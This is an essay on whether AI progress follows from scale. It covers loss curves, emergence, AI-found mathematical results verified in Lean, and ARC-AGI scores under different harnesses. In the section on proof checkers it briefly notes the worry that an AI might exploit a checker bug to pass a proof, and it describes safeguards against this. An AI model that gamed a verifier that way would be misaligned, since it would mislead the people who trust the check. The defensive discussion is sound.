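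In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a better predictor, and that other techniques mainly harness it. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%. Few people would guess from those percentages that only the model with the lower loss could do research mathematics.

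*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The HumanEval forecast makes this claim slightly too broad, but it holds for the abilities that matter most to the argument, which people matched to losses afterwards.

Pachocki has now made such a forecast. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which OpenAI would reach in the first half of 2027 at its recent pace. This forecast is public before the result, whereas OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecast together with the result. Pachocki gives a precise loss but does not specify the capabilities, so almost any impressive new model could satisfy the forecast, and it is not yet a severe test. It would become one if OpenAI named tasks that its models cannot do at a loss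 of 0.73 and should be able to do at 0.69.

Training after pretraining makes such forecasts harder. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a numerical reward for good results. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length before answering. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, shows the size of this gap, giving each model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

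| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored below both o1 and o3, the two reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. These figures refute the claim that a model's abilities follow from its pretraining loss. It could still be true that loss determines what a model can do after the best available further training, but testing this weaker claim would require knowing what the best training is.

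Even without further training, lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose every question has two possible answers. A cautious model always gives the correct one a probability of 40%, so its preferred answer is always wrong, and its loss is 0.92. A confident model gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on seven questions out of ten and 1% on the other three. It is right 70% of the time, but its loss is 1.39, because loss rises steeply when a model is confident and wrong. This case is artificial, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in use. The correlation is real, but it has to be measured for each kind of model.

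### Sudden abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that they appear only in larger models and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller ones. On several arithmetic and reasoning tasks, models scored near chance over a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply. If this is common, smoothly falling loss is a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do.

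Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the tester gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent and each token is right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
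|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As a network grows, its accuracy on individual tokens could rise steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many tokens were wrong, and the improvement became much smoother. Larger tests also showed that the small models were already doing slightly better than chance. They then produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric. This last experiment was a good test of their explanation because they had to say in advance which metrics would create a jump.

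Wei answered that people usually want the whole answer to be right. A sum with only most of its digits correct is useless to the person who asked for it. He is right that the harsh metric often measures what matters, but this does not make the jump unpredictable. A forecaster could extrapolate the accuracy on each token and then calculate the chance that the whole answer is right. OpenAI's researchers did something similar for HumanEval by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate.

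Some jumps in ability may remain when the metric changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models performed at chance on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous metric. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, which supports the claim that abilities follow from loss when the training data and method stay the same. But researchers can't tell where the next threshold is from one they found after models had crossed it.

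For most tasks the metric explanation seems better, and it helps the scaling program because smooth progress is easier to forecast. It also removes an argument some supporters liked, that a large enough network will acquire new abilities nobody can foresee. Any future success would fit that expectation, and no particular failure would count against it.

### First steps and missing parts

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, writing about early machine translation, warned against assuming that a successful first step means the remaining steps are similar. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later called this assumption the first-step fallacy and applied it to AI as a whole. He borrowed an example from his brother Stuart, an engineer: the first monkey to climb a tree got closer to the Moon, but it was not making progress toward a Moon landing.

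Loss is open to this objection because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard piece of reasoning, and a model's loss on each of those tokens is 5 units. Learning the reasoning perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.0005. A model could therefore move most of the way toward E by getting better at spelling, names and common phrases while still lacking the ability someone meant by general intelligence, and a researcher watching only the average would not notice.

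Dreyfus's example of climbing a tree to reach the moon works because we know how high trees grow. Nobody knows in advance where a method of building AI will stop, so the objection shows only that progress might end short of the goal. A critic who wants evidence that it will has to name a task the method won't be able to do. The prediction that AI would not manage research mathematics has since been tested, but an objection that names no task can be repeated after every advance and still be logically correct.

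Ben Goertzel, who edited the 2012 book on AGI theory with Wang, worries about the opposite error, that researchers will abandon a good design because its early versions do little. He believes that general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", in which different kinds of memory and learning make up for each other's failures. A system that lacks one important part may therefore perform far worse than the finished whole, and a test of partial progress would favor narrow programs built to pass it. This is quite possible, since other complex machines, such as airplanes, may not work at all when important parts are missing.

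The arithmetic resembles that of the ten-token answer, since a product of many factors stays near zero until nearly all of them are high. But Schaeffer and colleagues could measure accuracy on each token and watch it rise while the overall score stayed flat. Goertzel's argument becomes a way of escaping all evidence if nobody can measure the parts. It would work like this:

1. A partial system performs badly, and its builders say that parts are missing.
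2. They add the parts, it still performs badly, and they say that the parts do not yet work together properly.
3. They adjust the connections, and if nothing improves they discover that another part is needed.
4. If the system ever does something impressive, they count it as confirmation.

Poor results are about equally likely whether the design is good or hopeless, so their likelihood ratio is near 1. They should not discourage anyone, but they also give no reason to keep believing in the design for years. Supporters can get more informative results by listing the parts, setting a date for combining them, and first testing the synergy on a small scale. If two components make up for each other's weaknesses, the pair should solve problems that neither could solve alone, even with more computation. If several pairs fail such tests, there is much less reason to expect a sudden improvement at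 the end.

A supporter of scaling can also answer every failure by calling for a larger network. The difference so far is that scaling researchers have produced results along the way, at network sizes they specified beforehand.

### Dividing the credit

If a neural network becomes generally intelligent in the next few years, that would prove the sufficiency claim for some neural network. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis would also like it to confirm that size, data and computation were responsible, but this would be hard to establish because developers have also been changing their training methods.

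Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two causes. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using a method similar to item response theory. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since each family shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. At that rate, the gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 500 times as much computation with no improvement in methods.

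They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given capability had been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the best models were improving. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families, so the 500 in the example could be anything from about 190 to 6,300. The sixfold estimate has a correspondingly wide range, from no improvement to fiftyfold, so the data are consistent with better methods having accounted for most of the progress or rather little of it.

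Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's own records, is more definite that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company counts reinforcement learning in this total. These figures are hard to reconcile with a version of the scaling hypothesis in which ever larger training runs drive progress, though they are compatible with a broader version in which scale was necessary but is no longer the main source of improvement.

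Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling computation alone speeds up progress by 37%. Better methods are therefore partly due to computation. But this computation is used to run thousands of experiments, while the scaling hypothesis is about how large a network has to be, and a company could need enormous data centers to discover a small, efficient design.

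Data is just as hard to classify. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. More data is part of the scaling hypothesis, but much of this gain from data came from better filtering, which is a method. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot show.

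Sometimes there is no correct division to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 12 | 40 |

The total gain is 30 points. If developers adopt the new method first, it adds 2 points and the larger run adds 28. If they enlarge the run first, the larger run adds 10 points and the new method adds 20. The method's share of the gain is 7% or 67%, depending only on the order.

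Recent accelerations have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the scores up to September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's scores. A trend forecast can fail because AI did better than expected, and a supporter of scaling who had relied on it should count this as a miss. Their method for detecting accelerations also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so a detection by that method alone is far from a severe test.

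*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times faster. According to 机器之心's account, METR noted that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much. One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then did so while applying two years of accumulated research. If so, scale and method improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, though he doubts it.

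A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. This is another explanation made after the fact, but it predicts that a company that has not yet made the change will progress about twice as fast when it does, even if its pretraining runs stay the same size.

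An experiment could also compare the causes directly by training models with a 2020 recipe and a 2026 recipe, each at small and large scale, and filling in a table like the one above. Before it started, supporters of scaling would have to predict how well the 2020 recipe would do with 2026 levels of computation. If it came close to current models, scale would explain most of their success. If it fell far behind, their success would confirm a theory about training methods that nobody had fully stated in 2020.

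## Unsolved problems as tests

Naming a task in advance does little good if the system can pass by copying an answer, and an unsolved mathematical problem has no answer to copy. If capable people have tried to solve it for decades and failed, it is probably not trivial either. A reader or a computer can check a proof line by line without trusting its author, and a correct proof counts whether or not the author thinks like a person.

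Testing a system on unsolved problems removes human performance as the pass mark, but testers still judge difficulty partly by human ability, since decades of failure show only that a problem is hard for people. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which had been open for over a century, with the help of a program that checked nearly 2,000 map configurations. Nobody took the program for a general problem-solver, because Appel and Haken had supplied the ideas. To learn anything from a solved problem, a tester has to know what the system did and what people did.

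### Learning from the rules alone

Games provided an early case of a machine surpassing people without copying them. AlphaGo began by studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2018, had no human games to study. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing against itself:

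1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates who will win and which moves deserve attention. At first its estimates are worthless.
2. A search uses the estimates to look several moves ahead and pick a move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and to the actual result.

After nine hours of training at chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Neither the training nor the test used a human score, because the rules of chess determine who wins.

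AlphaZero needed exact rules and millions of practice games against itself, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Mathematics also has exact rules, but the language models that solved open problems in 2026 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including much of published mathematics. A skeptic can therefore suspect them, unlike AlphaZero, of copying.

### What a proof checker verifies

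In Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, a person or an AI writes a statement in a precise language and then a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. Thomas Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

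Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof.

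A less obvious mismatch occurs when a proof is correct but proves something other than the headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

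The checker may also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one try unless asked. Mathematicians now run important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner built one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if their author meant to deceive. Its strongest safeguard is comparator, a tool that checks that the theorem in the AI's code is the same as one in a separate, trusted file.

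*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the researcher Benjamin Friedman, objects that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". That's true for most readers, but unlike with most authorities, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n, but rescaling the grid can give more. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n unit pairs. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. He conjectured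 that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent would always approach 1 as n grew.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The older construction gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. If C were 1, the new formula would overtake the old one only when n had more than 10^30 digits, so nobody could have discovered the improvement by plotting points and counting.

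The sums of two squares in Erdős's construction come from the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems that have more symmetries, and proved that suitable systems exist using infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Number theorists knew these tools well but were very surprised that they were relevant to distances in a plane.

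OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gave a shorter version that people can follow. A complete Lean version followed in June. People chose the problem and checked the proof, but according to OpenAI the model produced it without human help.

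### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed in a small region around each point, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, polynomial formulas can reverse the whole map. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and subtracting y² from the first entry reverses it.

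On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. His post, quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, contained no long argument because none was needed. To check such a map, a reader multiplies out the determinant, confirms that the variables cancel, and finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which means no formula can reverse it. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short computer algebra code for this check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean.

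The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The division of labor is less clear than in the unit distance case. A rough count suggests that a blind search could not have found the map, even though the map is easy to check. The first of its three formulas has degree 7. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so three of them have up to 360. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try.

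### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed in a first attempt to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the fraction of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

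*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which credits both him and Claude with important parts of the work. Mathematicians had long been able to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves using Stepanov's method, which relies on polynomials with highly repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions from one group of symmetries to another, and worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

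The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies it on four grounds:

- The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
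- Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

Mathematicians certified the proof, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain it from end to end. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a prose version at 60,000 pages.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians have good reason to want both, but requiring them in a test of the system would bring back the human benchmark, since the same argument would become a proof once somebody understood it. Whether the system solved the problem depends only on whether the argument is correct.

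### Could it all be retrieval?

These results appear to refute the hypothesis that language models can only retrieve known answers or lightly rearrange them. If it were true, models should almost never correctly answer questions that nobody had answered before. Behavior seldom identifies the mechanism behind it, but it can rule one out if the success has no other explanation.

A problem listed as unsolved may already have a solution that the testers don't know about. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he had been unaware of. Unpublished work is harder to rule out. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumors about the origins of another proof, on the equations of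 fluid flow, though OpenAI denied all the allegations.

A hidden source is much less plausible for the unit distance problem. Most specialists believed the opposite of what the model proved, and Bloom was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked about the Jacobian conjecture shortly after the discovery, answered that no counterexample was known. This is weak evidence that the training text contained no counterexample, because models do not recall everything in their training text.

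A critic could still call the result a light rearrangement of existing mathematics, but the hypothesis would then no longer predict that models will fail at anything in particular. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, concedes in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". It used old tools in a new way, connecting class field towers to dots on a plane. A great deal of admired human mathematics would also count as light rearrangement by that standard.

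A model might also solve an unsolved problem by writing millions of attempts and keeping the one that passes, but this would not make the answer a case of retrieval. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, there are about 10^903 plausible texts of 3,000 characters, roughly a page. Correct proofs, even counting all their possible wordings, are such a tiny fraction of these texts that drawing them blindly would never work. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts has therefore already done nearly all the narrowing down. Sampling does increase the compute needed for each answer, which matters when comparing designs.

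People also chose the problems, and companies may not report their failures. Both are serious objections to treating the results as a success rate. Nobody can calculate that rate from the 722 papers without a count of the problems attempted. An earlier project did publish its failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

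But unreported failures cannot make the retrieval hypothesis plausible. A company that runs enough benchmarks will eventually get a high score by luck, but discarding failed proofs does not make a false one correct. If a system that could only retrieve had a one-in-a-million chance of solving any given open problem, its chance of solving at least one in 10,000 secret attempts would be about 1%. It is also less of a worry that the Riemann hypothesis was chosen after the fact. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it for decades as a warning sign of very capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters did not expect one until 2035.

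The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that AI could not have found the proof alone, and that the proof depended on Alpöge's talent, on Lean and on a library that people had spent years building. This is a fair reason not to credit the whole proof to Claude. The use of Lean also complicates any contest between design programs, because Lean is a symbolic system and supporters of symbolic AI can claim some of the credit. The argument against retrieval is stronger for the unit distance result, because the model had much less help.

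### From proofs to other work

Refuting the retrieval hypothesis does not establish general intelligence. The three problems come from different branches of mathematics, but all have exact statements and answers that are easy to check. Easy checking also helps developers, who can reward a model in training for every correct answer, much as AlphaZero was rewarded for winning games. We should therefore expect AI to be better at mathematics than at most other work, and a tester who looked only at mathematics would overestimate the range of work it can do.

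Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else. The comparison seems too harsh for a general-purpose model, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Both expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, and they disagree mainly about how much of the world meets that condition. A manager who reorganizes a hospital has nothing like a proof checker to verify the plan, and LeCun has long argued that the physical world is much harder to learn from than text.

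Even within mathematics, the three results are not a broad sample. Two are counterexamples, and several experts whom OpenAI consulted about the unit distance problem said that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically. Such proofs usually require entirely new insights that mathematicians can apply to other problems, according to Scientific American. The third result is a proof, but Alpöge guided much of the work.

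A choice of research problem is harder to check than a proof or a counterexample. People chose all three of these problems, and OpenAI expects people to keep deciding which problems matter and what to pursue next. A tester might find out whether a model could make such decisions by showing it pairs of research proposals and asking which of each pair is better.

Scoring a model by its agreement with experts would penalize a model with better judgment than theirs whenever it disagreed with them. Researchers could avoid this by carrying out both proposals in each pair and seeing which one worked. That could take months for a single pair, whereas OpenAI's models needed an average of three hours for each of their 722 papers.

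## When failure counts against a program

A correct proof shows that a system can produce one. A failed test is harder to interpret, because something other than the design may be at fault. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a theory yields no prediction by itself. The physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing unknown is disturbing them. If the prediction turns out wrong, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which.

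The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier faced this problem twice. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory implied. Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet, and calculated where another one would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. He later explained Mercury's irregular orbit in the same way, with an unseen planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades, but Vulcan does not exist, and this time Newton's theory was at fault. In both cases it was reasonable to blame an auxiliary assumption, and astronomers could test the new explanation with a telescope.

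In a test of an AI system, one auxiliary assumption is that the harness works. The harness is the software around a model that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program's claim is true and a 40% chance that the harness is faulty. With a sound harness, the system passes a test with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. With a faulty one, it passes with probability 0.05 either way. A failure has probability 0.44 if the claim is true and 0.92 if it is false, so the observer's confidence in the claim drops from 50% to 32%. If the observer had known that the harness was sound, the same failure would have reduced that confidence to 10%. The failure also raises the probability of a faulty harness from 40% to 56%.

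### Puzzles that people find easy

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 with a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus some experience, into new skills.

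The puzzles follow from this definition. Each has its own rule, so memorizing other puzzles should not help, and gives only a few examples, too few for ordinary training. A system that could only recall its training data should therefore fail. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Chollet kept only puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles for the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Those puzzles take a person about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. Choosing puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines guarantees that people will do better. Someone could just as well collect problems that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as twenty-digit multiplication. A low ARC score therefore can't show that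 a design is worse than a person at problems in general. It does show a gap in the range of problems the system can solve, which is worrying because the rules are simple and the puzzles need no specialist knowledge.

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that large language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition had already reached about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Chollet took the language models' low scores as evidence that enlarging pretrained networks would not produce the ability to handle new problems. In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a model that scored 80% within a year would put AI on track for general intelligence. Chollet said it quite possibly would, though he would prefer to see that score from a model trained only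 on the basic ideas behind the puzzles.

Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC puzzles, so the result did not fully match the case Chollet had described, but he changed his mind anyway. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. He also proposed a new condition, that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Although this is a demanding standard for matching people, it is a poor way to judge a non-brain-like design, which might handle an enormous range of tasks and still fail at one odd kind that people find easy.

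Chollet kept part of his earlier view. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper still holds that a base language model, one that answers without first reasoning at length, can only recall and interpolate, and it reports that the base models of March 2026 did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. The early failures were thus evidence against the claim that a larger pretrained network would be enough, but much weaker evidence against neural networks in general, since developers had not yet tried training them to reason.

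By then the successes had also become harder to interpret. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta. These are ARC's color codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer new to them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 24% as the best score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the rise came from practice on similar puzzles.

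### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colors and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no rules and no goal. Each completed level earns a score based on the number of actions:

level score = (actions a person needed / actions the system needed)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Human performance therefore sets the pass mark and is also the unit in which scores are measured. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

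The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two newer models that also scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presented the findings as flaws in the models. OpenAI looked at similar records and suspected the harness. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, and 13.3% on the 25 public ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

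OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI did not report a new score on the semi-private games, so the tripling does not apply to the 7.8%.

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness returns the model's visible replies, including any notes it chose to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's own system, which preserves the reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

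| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two most quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 percentage points. Extra effort helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Adapter, perhaps because the model loses its earlier reasoning under the Standard harness and has to work the game out again on each move.

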